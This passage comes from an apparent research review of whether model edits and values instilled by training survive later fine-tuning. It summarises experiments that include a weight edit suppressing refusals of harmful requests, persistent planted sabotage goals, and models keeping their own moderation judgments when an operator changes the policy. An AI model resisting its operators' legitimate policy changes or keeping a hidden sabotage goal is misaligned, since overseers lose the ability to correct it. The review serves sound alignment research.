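| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 98.74 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31 | 84.74 | 98.98 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 81.22 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13 | 54.52 | 24.74 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 24.36 |

Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J, but it removed most of the AlphaEdit edits in the other two models. In GPT-J, LoRA damaged the edits more than full fine-tuning did, even though it restricts how the weights can change. Larger batches of edits were usually more fragile. When Cheng and colleagues made 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J instead of 1,000, LoRA lowered the success rate from 89.81 to 49.97 percent.

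In GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning raised MEMIT's success rate slightly, because some edits that had failed began to work. For example, one edit was meant to make the model give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, but the edited model answered "United States" and switched to English only after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made together can interfere with each other, and that fine-tuning sometimes weakens the interfering edit.

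A success rate therefore combines losses and gains. To count the losses separately, they introduced the Edit Flip Ratio (EFR), the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. If $s_i$ is 1 when edit $i$ works and 0 when it doesn't,

$$\text{EFR} = \frac{\text{number of edits with } s_i^{\text{before}} = 1 \text{ and } s_i^{\text{after}} = 0}{\text{number of edits with } s_i^{\text{before}} = 1}$$

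Suppose 90 of 100 edits work at first. Fine-tuning breaks 18 of them and fixes 8 of the 10 that had failed, so 80 work afterward. The success rate falls by only 10 points, but the EFR is 18/90, or 20 percent.

The published EFRs are hard to reconcile with the success rates. For the 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, the success rate fell from 89.81 to 49.97 percent, so at least 44 percent of the working edits must have failed, but the reported EFR is 25.27 percent. In another case, the success rate fell by 66.17 points, but the reported EFR is zero. The two measures may use different criteria for success, and the raw success rates are the safer evidence.

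The idea behind the ratio is still useful for dispositions. A model edited for honesty could get the same average score before and after fine-tuning even if it had stopped admitting failed tests and started admitting bad translations. Counting the situations where the model behaved as intended before fine-tuning but not after would reveal the change.

*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that edits to image generators, including one that reduced gender stereotypes about professions, also generally weakened after unrelated fine-tuning.

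### Edited facts fade faster than pretrained ones

Fine-tuning can also damage knowledge from a model's original training, so the loss of an edited fact might be ordinary forgetting. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts the model already knew. They filtered the fine-tuning data to remove text that shared key words with either set, so that the data could neither contradict the edits nor reinforce the old facts.

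| Facts still correct in Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning (percent) | Edited facts | Pretrained facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4 | 82.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact | 63.4 | 83.1 |
| MALMEN, which trains a second network to calculate the edit | 81.5 | 81.7 |

Later fine-tuning removed almost a fifth of MALMEN's edits but almost none of the remaining pretrained facts. The edits can seem to last as well as the pretrained facts because all the edits worked at first, whereas editing alone had already reduced the share of pretrained facts the model retained from 100 percent to about 80.

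In GPT-2 XL, answers edited in with ROME survived fine-tuning less well than pretrained answers, even though the edited answers had a probability above 99 percent and the pretrained ones around 60 percent. Wen and Zhang's explanation is that a pretrained fact appears in the training data in many different phrasings, while an edit typically relies on a single phrasing or changes only certain layers. They didn't test this directly, though their explanation fits the finding in *Believe It or Not* that varied documents implant a fact more deeply than paraphrases do.

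When an edit faded, the original answer rarely came back. In one example, ROME changed a model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and the edited model assigned Apple a probability of 99.2 percent. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, the model's three most likely answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. A tester who checks only whether the old behavior has returned can therefore miss the loss of an edit.

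The two studies differ on whether freezing the edited layers protects the edits during fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang edited one fact at a time in an early layer of GPT-2 XL. When they fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of 48, the edited facts lasted as well as facts learned in pretraining. When they fine-tuned just five neighboring layers, retention was worst when the edited layer was in the middle of the five. But when Cheng and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit and then fine-tuned only the unedited layers, the edits' success rate still fell from 100 to 60.30 percent.

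Cheng and colleagues also report that fine-tuning every layer of this model did less harm, leaving 90.55 percent of the edits working. That comparison is doubtful, because their main results for the same edits in Llama 2 are between 48.60 and 56.90 percent, and they give the 90.55 figure for GPT-2 XL. The result for the frozen layers matters more here, because about 40 percent of the edits stopped working even though fine-tuning had not changed the weights that contained them.

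### How to build brevity into the weights

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five models with 3 to 14 billion weights each and measured each edit's effect on behavior and its presence in the weights. One edit shortened the models' answers, and a separate edit made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The brevity edit shows how a steering direction becomes part of a model's weights.

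The researchers calculated a direction $d$ at each layer the same way as a trait direction and scaled it to length 1. They used prompts that invite long answers, such as a request to explain the stock market, with and without an instruction to reply very briefly, so $d$ points toward brief answers.

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input $z$ into an output $h = Wz$, which the layer adds to the model's activations. The edit replaces $W$ with

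$$W' = W + a\,dd^\top W$$

where $a$ sets the strength. The new output is

$$W'z = h + a\,(d^\top h)\,d$$

The number $d^\top h$ measures how far the old output already pointed along $d$. The edit multiplies that part of the output by $1 + a$ and leaves the rest alone. For example, let $d = (0.8, 0.6)$, $h = (2, 4)$ and $a = 0.5$. Then $d^\top h = 1.6 + 2.4 = 4$, and the new output is

$$(2, 4) + 0.5 \times 4 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (3.6, 5.2)$$

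which points 6 units along $d$ instead of 4. If the old output had no part along $d$, the edit would do nothing, so it can only strengthen a tendency the model already has.

Setting the strength to $a = 1$ in every layer produced garbled text in early tests, so Glass and colleagues ran an automated search over 200 settings that varied the strength by layer. They looked for settings that shortened answers by more than 35 percent while changing the model's output on ordinary prompts as little as possible.

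The experiment measured brevity as the average length of answers to 300 prompts, but every prompt included a request for a very brief answer. The result therefore shows how short the answers are when a user asks for brevity. The experiment didn't measure whether the model is brief without being asked, which is what a disposition edit would normally aim for.

### How much of the effect remained

The researchers edited the models, then fine-tuned all the weights in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 example answers from the public dataset OpenOrca. Reinforcement learning used a different set of prompts, and a separate model scored the answers.

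The preservation ratio compares the effect that remains after fine-tuning with the original effect. If $B$ is the measured behavior, either the refusal rate or the average length,

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{B_{\text{unedited}} - B_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{B_{\text{unedited}} - B_{\text{edited}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the whole effect remains, and 0 means the model is back where it started. The unedited Llama 3.1 8B refused 96 percent of 100 harmful requests. The edit lowered this to 1 percent, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 51 percent:

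$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{0.96 - 0.51}{0.96 - 0.01} = \frac{0.45}{0.95} \approx 0.47$$

For brevity in Qwen3 14B, the average answer was 30.8 tokens long before the edit, 17.1 after it and 26.8 after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{30.8 - 26.8}{30.8 - 17.1} = \frac{4.0}{13.7} \approx 0.29$$

The ratio is unstable when the original effect is small, because that effect is the denominator. Qwen3 already gave short answers, so the edit removed only 13.7 tokens, compared with 84.7 in Llama 3.1 8B. If fine-tuning made both models' answers 10 tokens longer, the ratio would fall by 0.73 in Qwen3 but by only 0.12 in Llama. A small original effect also magnifies measurement errors, and the ratio is undefined if the edit had no effect. Testers should therefore report the raw values as well. Qwen3's raw values confirm that the loss was real, since fine-tuning made the edited model's answers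 57 percent longer.

| Preservation ratio | Refusal, supervised | Refusal, reinforcement | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

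The refusal-suppression and brevity edits both kept nearly all their effect through reinforcement learning. Under supervised fine-tuning, the refusal-suppression edit lost 69 percent of its effect on average. After the same training, the three Llama models kept the whole effect of the brevity edit, while the other two models lost most or all of it.

Some of these changes could come from the fine-tuning data rather than the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues also fine-tuned unedited models. After reinforcement learning, these gave answers of 95.9 tokens on average, compared with 59.4 for the edited models, so the edit still had an effect. But the researchers had no such control for brevity under supervised fine-tuning, so the ratios of 1.18 and 1.22 may be partly due to the example answers teaching the models to be brief.

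The control for refusal is of limited use because four of the five unedited models already refused at least 96 percent of requests, so their rates had almost no room to rise. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average rate only from 90 to 94 percent, but it raised SOLAR's from 60 to 79 percent. The edited SOLAR refused 62 percent after the same training, which gives a ratio of about zero against the original model but suggests some remaining effect against the fine-tuned control. The choice of comparison also mattered in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), where most of an apparent relapse in Gemma models disappeared after the researchers subtracted the original model's own change.

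### How much of the edit remained

If fine-tuning had simply reversed the edits, the edited matrices would have moved back toward their original values. Glass and colleagues measured this with a vector recovery ratio. The length of $d^\top W$ shows how strongly a matrix can write along the direction $d$, and the ratio is the part of the edit's change in that length that fine-tuning has undone:

$$\rho = \frac{\|d^\top W_{\text{fine-tuned}}\| - \|d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\|}{\|d^\top W_{\text{unedited}}\| - \|d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\|}$$

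Suppose a brevity edit raises the length from 10 to 15 and fine-tuning lowers it to 14.9. Then $\rho = (14.9 - 15)/(10 - 15) = 0.02$, so fine-tuning has undone 2 percent of the edit's effect. This scale runs the opposite way from the preservation ratio, since 0 means the effect is intact.

| Edit and fine-tuning | Effect on behavior lost, average (percent) | Edit undone in the weights, average (percent) | Edit undone in the weights, highest (percent) |
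|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, supervised | 69 | 1.02 | 1.86 |
| Refusal, reinforcement | 2 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Brevity, supervised | 27 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Brevity, reinforcement | −3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The main result, in the first row, is that fine-tuning removed 69 percent of the edit's effect on refusals but undid only about 1 percent of the edit itself. Across all 20 runs, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.23, which could easily be due to chance. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a weak link, but undoing 1 percent of the edit is unlikely to explain such a large loss of effect.

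A low $\rho$ alone would not prove that an edit was intact, because the ratio compares only lengths. If an edit changed $d^\top W$ from $(3, 0)$ to $(4.5, 0)$ and fine-tuning then changed it to $(2.7, 3.6)$, the length would still be 4.5 and $\rho$ would be 0, even though the matrix had changed a lot. The researchers therefore also calculated how much of the edit the fine-tuning update cancels. With $E = W_{\text{edited}} - W_{\text{unedited}}$ and $U = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{edited}}$, this is

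$$\text{reversal fraction} = -\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\|E\|^2}$$

where $\langle U, E\rangle$ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. In the example, $E$ is $(1.5, 0)$ and $U$ is $(-1.8, 3.6)$ along $d$, so the fraction is $2.7/2.25 = 1.2$, which correctly shows that fine-tuning cancelled the whole edit and more. In the experiment, the fraction averaged 0.09 percent and never exceeded 0.79 percent.

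Fine-tuning did, however, change the weights along the edited direction $d$ about 2.9 times as much as along random directions. In the six runs that allowed a comparison with the original weight pattern, these changes were nearly at right angles to it, so they did little to restore it.

### How an intact edit can stop working

An edit can stay in the weights and still lose its effect, because an edited matrix affects behavior only through the rest of the network. Suppose a brevity edit makes a layer's output 1.5 times as strong along direction $d$, and fine-tuning then makes a later layer respond to that direction only two thirds as strongly. The two changes cancel, so the answers are as long as before the edit, even though every edited weight still has its edited value. Fine-tuning could also lengthen the answers through a different direction without changing the brevity signal.

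Finding the edit in the weights therefore doesn't show that it still works. In Cheng and colleagues' frozen-layer experiment, the edited weights could not change, but many of the facts still disappeared. Conversely, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), training made a GPT-2 model less toxic while barely changing the weights that promote toxic text.

Glass and colleagues did not trace how the refusals came back. They measured only the two kinds of matrix that held most of the edit, and other weights may have compensated for it. Other research suggests possible explanations. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), researchers removed the neurons for a concept and retrained the model, and neurons that had represented similar concepts came to represent the removed one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components that become important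 after researchers disable the main ones. Refusal of harmful requests learned in a model's original training may have such backups, while a newly implanted behavior may not.

If the model now refuses through other directions, a developer who tries to repair the edit by strengthening it may achieve little. Glass and colleagues expect this but did not test it. A developer could check by steering the fine-tuned model along the original direction and comparing the effect with that of the same steering before fine-tuning. Whichever directions the model uses, only new behavioral tests can show whether the disposition lasted.

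### Why some effects lasted and others didn't

Glass and colleagues think an edit loses more of its effect when later training rewards the opposite behavior. They estimate that about 0.1 percent of the OpenOrca examples, or roughly 260 in their sample, are refusals, and that few directly discourage brevity. This fits the averages for supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain why Qwen3 and SOLAR lost their brevity when trained on the same data as the Llama models, which kept it. Qwen3 and SOLAR also kept the least of the refusal edit, so something about the models themselves probably matters.

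The researchers also never varied the number of opposing examples. To test their explanation, they could fine-tune copies of one edited model on the same data, with refusals making up 0, 0.1 or 1 percent of the examples. If the explanation is right, the edit's effect should shrink as the percentage of refusals rises.

The results don't show that reinforcement learning undoes less of an edit's effect than supervised fine-tuning does, because the two setups used different data and training settings. The supervised one ran for more than twice as many steps at ten times the learning rate, so each step could change the weights more. Its data also contained written refusals for the model to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning could discourage harmful answers only by giving them low scores.

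Glass and colleagues tested five fairly small models and updated all the weights during fine-tuning. They expect the edit to stay in the weights under LoRA too, but the behavior may not last, given the losses in the fact-editing experiments. They also didn't test any models trained to be brief, so the experiment doesn't show whether a calculated edit lasts longer than a trained one.

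## Do values instilled by training last through later training?

The brevity and refusal edits came from a formula that changed a few kinds of weight matrix. A value learned from many examples or documents might be harder to erase. Several groups have trained a value into a model, trained the model on something else and measured the value again. Their results seem to conflict, partly because "lasting" can mean three things.

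A model keeps its level if its score for the value is as high after the later training as before. It keeps its lead if it still scores higher than a control model that had the same later training but was never taught the value. It resists reversal if its score stays high even when the later training opposes the value. Suppose a model trained to be honest admits 80 percent of its mistakes and a control admits 40 percent. If later training lowers these figures to 50 and 10, the honest model has kept its lead but not its level. If both models end at 80 percent instead, it has kept its level but no longer has a lead.

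### Unrelated training

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instilled values during pretraining, much earlier than most developers do. They wrote a constitution and had a language model add short first-person comments based on it to about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. They then trained five models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The training data included the comments from the start for two models, only in the final stage of pretraining for one, and never for the two controls. They then trained all five to act as assistants on the same 300,000 conversations.

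To test whether the effects would last, the researchers trained each model on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model then scored lower on two tests, one of following the constitution and one of avoiding risky choices in moral dilemmas. The two models that had seen the comments from the start still scored highest on both. The size of the drop is uncertain because the chemistry training left the models unable to answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to change the scoring.

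Resistance to harmful requests held up much worse than values did. On one standard set, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model, and early training gave no clear protection. When the researchers removed the direction in the activations that drives refusals, refusals broke down in every model, but the early-trained models still did better on values. A test of values is therefore a poor guide to refusals, and vice versa.

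In a second version of the experiment, the researchers mixed 3,000 safety examples from the original assistant training into the chemistry data. This method, called replay, kept the success rate of harmful requests at about 2 percent and also restored the value scores. It's an easy fix for a developer who controls the later training. But the result doesn't show that the values would last without replay, and a customer who fine-tunes the model may not include the replay data.

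### Ordinary post-training

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers can instill a value before post-training, for example by training the model on synthetic documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The value then has to last through a lot of further training.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that values instilled during pretraining can last through post-training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and gave one of them extra documents, about 1 percent of its data, in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations. Before post-training, this model chose the misaligned option in 9 percent of test questions, compared with 45 percent for the control. Both models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward,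 when a system prompt asked them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rate was 9 percent for the model given the extra documents and 34 percent for the control.

A worse starting point did not last in the same way. Another model, trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs, began slightly worse than the control but ended up better than it after the same post-training. The documents could also easily influence the test results, because the researchers had generated the documents from the test questions.

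OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat this with a model the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens of the well-behaved documents, another on the same number of tokens of the misbehaving ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

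OpenAI reports that the effects of the misaligned documents tended to disappear after the reasoning training. On the questions used by Tice and colleagues, the three models still scored in the expected order, though closer together. On chat tests, the two sets of documents mostly led to similar scores, and on agent tests, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. The result is therefore partly about how widely the documents affected behavior, since they still made a difference in situations like those they described but no consistent difference elsewhere.

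Two studies of compassion toward animals tested much smaller interventions. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents that link compassion to good outcomes, and another on a similar number of compassionate question-and-answer pairs. They measured compassion with ANIMA, 26 questions on topics such as farming and wildlife. Then they trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

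| Later training examples | Trained on documents (percent) | Trained on question-and-answer pairs (percent) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 0.5 |

Between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, both models' compassion scores rose, but the second model's rose faster, and the document-trained model lost its lead. The second model had also been taught compassion, so the table shows that documents lost their advantage over another way of teaching the same value. A model trained on documents about urban density was a better control. After ordinary instruction training, the model trained on animal documents still showed significantly more compassion toward people than this control did.

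Even the first row doesn't compare the two methods on equal terms, because the document model had trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the other model on 0.19 million. ANIMA scores also partly reflect skill at answering questions. General instruction training raised a base model's score from 10.2 percent to between 17 and 20 percent.

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the subject of the later training matters. They took a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 3,000 compassion documents and trained copies of it on either general helpfulness or coding. The scores are for 30 English questions from a newer version of ANIMA.

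| Later training | Compassion score (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| Helpfulness, 5,000 supervised examples | 35.7 |
| Coding, 5,000 supervised examples | 65.2 |
| Helpfulness, reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts | 15.4 |
| Coding, reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts | 30.3 |

One question came from a rancher who was thinking of culling wild horses. The model trained on helpfulness discussed only logistics and costs, while the one trained on coding called culling effective but also raised ethical concerns and described fertility control. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data overlaps with moral judgment inside the model and coding data doesn't, but they did not measure this.

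Training on coding preserved the model's compassion only when the training was supervised. With reinforcement learning, the compassion score halved. The two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models, so they differed in more than subject. The supervised helpfulness data may have damaged the model more generally. Training on it lowered the model's score from 56 to 22 percent on control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that can't feel, while coding training raised that score to 78 percent. Without a third subject, such as mathematics, the study can't show whether coding is unusually safe or this helpfulness data is unusually harmful.

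The most favorable result comes from Anthropic, where Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic training, and the other three were first trained on documents about Claude's constitution. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments aimed at harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout, on both the constitution tests and the misbehavior tests, though the generic version also improved.

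Li and colleagues taught models their intended values through documents before fine-tuning them. They kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. At every size, models that had read the documents misbehaved less than controls that had not. But when the fine-tuning examples included written reasoning, a Qwen3-32B control misbehaved almost as little as its counterpart at the largest sizes. Both were then close to zero misbehavior, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

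### Why the studies disagree

The table separates level from lead. None of these studies trained directly against the value, so they don't show whether it resists reversal.

| Study | Later training | Level | Lead over a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Chemistry | Fell | Kept by the models trained early |
| Tice and colleagues | Chat and preference training | About the same | Smaller but still large |
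| OpenAI | Reasoning, without safety training | About the same on questions like the documents | Kept on those questions, absent on most others |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | General instructions | Fell, then partly recovered | Lost to question-and-answer training; kept over unrelated documents |
| Seawell and colleagues | Helpfulness or coding | Fell in three of four runs | Not measured |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Rose | Kept |

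Much of the difference between OpenAI's result and Anthropic's is probably due to what the later training rewarded. Anthropic's environments rewarded harmlessness, which the documents had also taught, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. A value can easily survive training that reinforces it, so Anthropic's result is weak evidence about whether the value would survive training that doesn't reward it.

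Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A model can follow a charter, which has rules on fairness and qualifications but none on price, or it can pick the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained the models on assignments where following the charter also meant picking the cheapest crew, and tested them on assignments where it didn't.

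After supervised training on the ambiguous assignments, a midtrained version of Gemma 4 26B followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning with no written reasoning before the answer, the lead was only 8 points. The reward was the same whichever motive the model had, so it didn't favor following the charter for its own sake. When allowed to reason first, the midtrained model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then chose the cheaper crew, so it still had the information but often didn't act on it.

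Late training may be enough for situations the training documents cover but too weak for others. Tice and colleagues found that documents added in the last 1 percent of training worked nearly as well as documents spread throughout, but they tested questions the documents had covered. Minder and colleagues found that comments added only at the end barely changed a model's values, and their tests included dilemmas the comments never targeted. The studies also used different models and data, which may explain some of the difference in results.

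Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because they trained on documents after a model had learned to follow instructions, while Tice and colleagues started earlier. They did train in that order when comparing documents with question-and-answer pairs. But the experiment they are trying to explain is a different one, which started from a base model, and ordinary supervised training greatly reduced compassion there too. The amount of data is a likelier cause, since Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many document tokens.

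### Training that opposes the value

In the trading experiment, a very small amount of opposing data reversed a preference. Baines and colleagues midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about the charter. After training on 8,192 ambiguous assignments, the model followed the charter in 90 percent of cases where the motives conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of those assignments, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the cheaper crew, it did so in 13 percent. A model midtrained to prefer the cheapest crew was somewhat more resistant. Two percent of opposing examples lowered its rate of choosing that crew from 92 to 46 percent.

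The two percent matters more than its size suggests because only those examples gave the model information about which motive to follow, and they all favored the same one. This helps with a question left open by the work on built-in steering, which never varied the share of opposing examples. It doesn't settle that question, since the trading task is artificial and most conditions had only one training run.

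The reversal was also hard to detect by asking the model about its values. The model that now usually chose the cheaper crew described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that followed it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI ran a test with a more realistic kind of opposing data. They fine-tuned both their trait-trained model and a baseline model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

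| Evaluation | Drop in the baseline | Drop in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behavior | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The two health evaluations measure what the fine-tuning on bad medical advice directly targeted, and there the trait-trained model lost almost as much as the baseline. In the other three rows, it lost much less than the baseline. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a trained-in value resists reversal, and stronger evidence that a model can lose the value in one area without losing it in others. The similar health losses also make it less likely that the trait-trained model did better elsewhere just because it had learned less from the bad advice.

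However, this baseline had not been through any reinforcement learning, unlike the one in the paper's main comparisons. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's behavior harder to change, so they can't attribute the resistance to the trait training in particular. They call the evidence preliminary. Tice and colleagues looked for similar protection against emergent misalignment in their own models and did not find it.

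### When resistance to change is unwanted

These measures don't distinguish good values from bad ones, so a planted goal of sabotage that survives safety training also counts as persistent. Even an ordinary, well-meant habit can be a problem if it stops a model from following a legitimate instruction. OpenAI's 15 traits include corrigibility, and a model with that trait should let the people responsible for it change some of its other habits.

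Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, studied this problem in content moderation. They asked two open models whether to allow or remove 500 health claims and 500 social media posts, without giving them a policy. Then they supplied a stricter or looser policy, as a website operator might, and counted how many decisions changed. Under the looser policy on health claims, Llama 3.1 8B reversed 69.4 percent of its decisions to remove a claim. Under the stricter policy, it reversed only 10.2 percent of its decisions to allow a claim.

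The second figure overstates the model's resistance to change because it includes claims labeled as true, which should stay up even under the strict policy, according to the paper's key. The model reversed its decision on 17.2 percent of the claims labeled as false, all of which it should have removed, so it still seriously failed to follow the operator's policy.

Barreto and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples of each policy, which should have made the policy easier to apply. The share of reversed decisions fell in six of eight cases, but this is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. In three of the six, the researchers had only about a third of the planned 1,500 training examples. In another, Llama under the strict policy on hate speech, most of the unchanged decisions concerned posts that were neither hateful nor offensive. The policy allows those posts, so the fine-tuned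 model was following its training when it left them up. Fine-tuning clearly helped in one case, raising Llama's share of reversed decisions under the strict policy on health claims from 10.2 to 45.2 percent.

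## What would a convincing persistence test have to show?

A convincing persistence test has to rule out other explanations for an apparently lasting change. Suppose a developer edits a model to stop it from hiding its mistakes, fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations, and finds that it still hides few mistakes. The edit may have lasted, but there are other possibilities. For example, the fine-tuning might have made any model more honest, the edited model might be refusing more requests, or the tests might leave out the situations where the old habit survives. This example and all its figures are invented.

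### Fix the claim and the tests in advance

The claim being tested should be specific enough to be proved false, which "the honesty edit is robust" is not. A developer could instead claim that the edit keeps at least half of its effect in English chats after 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on customer-service conversations. The developer should also define the behavior, for instance by saying whether a model counts as hiding a mistake it never noticed. In *Position*, a critique of research on human-like AI failures such as deception, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) recommend also stating what such a definition leaves out.

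The developer then commits to a fixed set of tests, including the prompts, the number of answers to each, the grader and the rule for ambiguous answers. Otherwise the edit might seem to last only because the developer chose tests that favored it.

A convincing persistence test would have to use the same grader in the first and second tests, because switching graders could make a change appear to fade when it hadn't. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different language-model graders and slightly different cutoffs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

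Written predictions also make it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, researchers trained two small models to ignore misleading hints, such as a user's wrong guess at an answer, and recorded their predictions before each experiment. Only 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored matched the predictions, and they published the failed predictions too. This kind of evidence would be stronger if an outside party held the record, which these researchers kept themselves.

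### Test matched trigger contexts

An edit may work only on prompts that resemble its training data. In the hint experiment, the training prompts always had the hint before the question. With the hint in that position, the four training methods removed between 72 and 97 percent of the cases in which a model followed a wrong hint. With the hint at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of such cases, and a third made one of the models follow wrong hints more often than before.

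To catch this, the developer writes pairs of requests that differ only in a suspected trigger, such as an attached file. In some pairs, only one request should contain signs of a test, because the later training might make a model better at recognizing tests. The developer needs to run every pair before and after the later training, because that training could weaken old triggers or create new ones.

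The test should also include contexts where the opposite behavior is correct. In the hint experiment, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to discount hints in general. An honesty edit could similarly make a model confess to mistakes it never made.

In the constructed example, the edit works in plain chat but has never worked when the user attaches a file.

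### Give an unedited model the same later training

The developer fine-tunes the edited model and an unedited copy on the same conversations, in the same order and with the same settings.

| Share of mistakes hidden (constructed) | Unedited model | Edited model | Lead of the edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, before fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Plain chat, after fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
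| File attached, before fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| File attached, after fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

In plain chat, the preservation ratio is

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.20}{0.40 - 0.10} \approx 0.67$$

so the edit seems to have kept two thirds of its effect, and the developer's claim passes. But this compares a fine-tuned model with one that had no fine-tuning. The unedited model became more honest too, and the ratio gives the edit credit for that improvement. Control-adjusted persistence uses the fine-tuned control instead:

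$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{adj}} = \frac{B_{\text{unedited, fine-tuned}} - B_{\text{edited, fine-tuned}}}{B_{\text{unedited}} - B_{\text{edited}}} = \frac{0.30 - 0.20}{0.40 - 0.10} \approx 0.33$$

Only a third of the original effect remains, and the claim fails. The developer therefore has to choose the measure before seeing the results.

Averaging the two contexts makes the plain ratio even more misleading. The edited model then hides 25 percent of its mistakes both before and after fine-tuning, so the plain ratio is 1, while the adjusted ratio is still one third. Neither ratio exists for requests with files alone, because the edit had no effect there to preserve. The developer should report that context separately, as one where the edit failed from the start.

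Adjusting for a control can also make an edit look more durable. In the hint experiment, the Gemma models appeared to lose 19 to 45 percent of their improvement, but this loss mostly disappeared after the adjustment.

Later training can cause bad behavior by itself. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, about 5 percent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Without a control, a developer could mistake such behavior for the return of an old disposition.

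The adjusted ratio measures only the edited model's lead, so the developer should report the raw rates beside it to show the level.

An unedited control also can't show whether any extra training would have done as much as the edit. In the hint experiment, training Gemma on its own answers to questions without hints produced two thirds of the reduction that one method achieved on the trained kind of hint. The developer should therefore add a control with a neutral edit, which uses the same method and amount of data but doesn't teach honesty.

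### Add a model that acquired the trait another way

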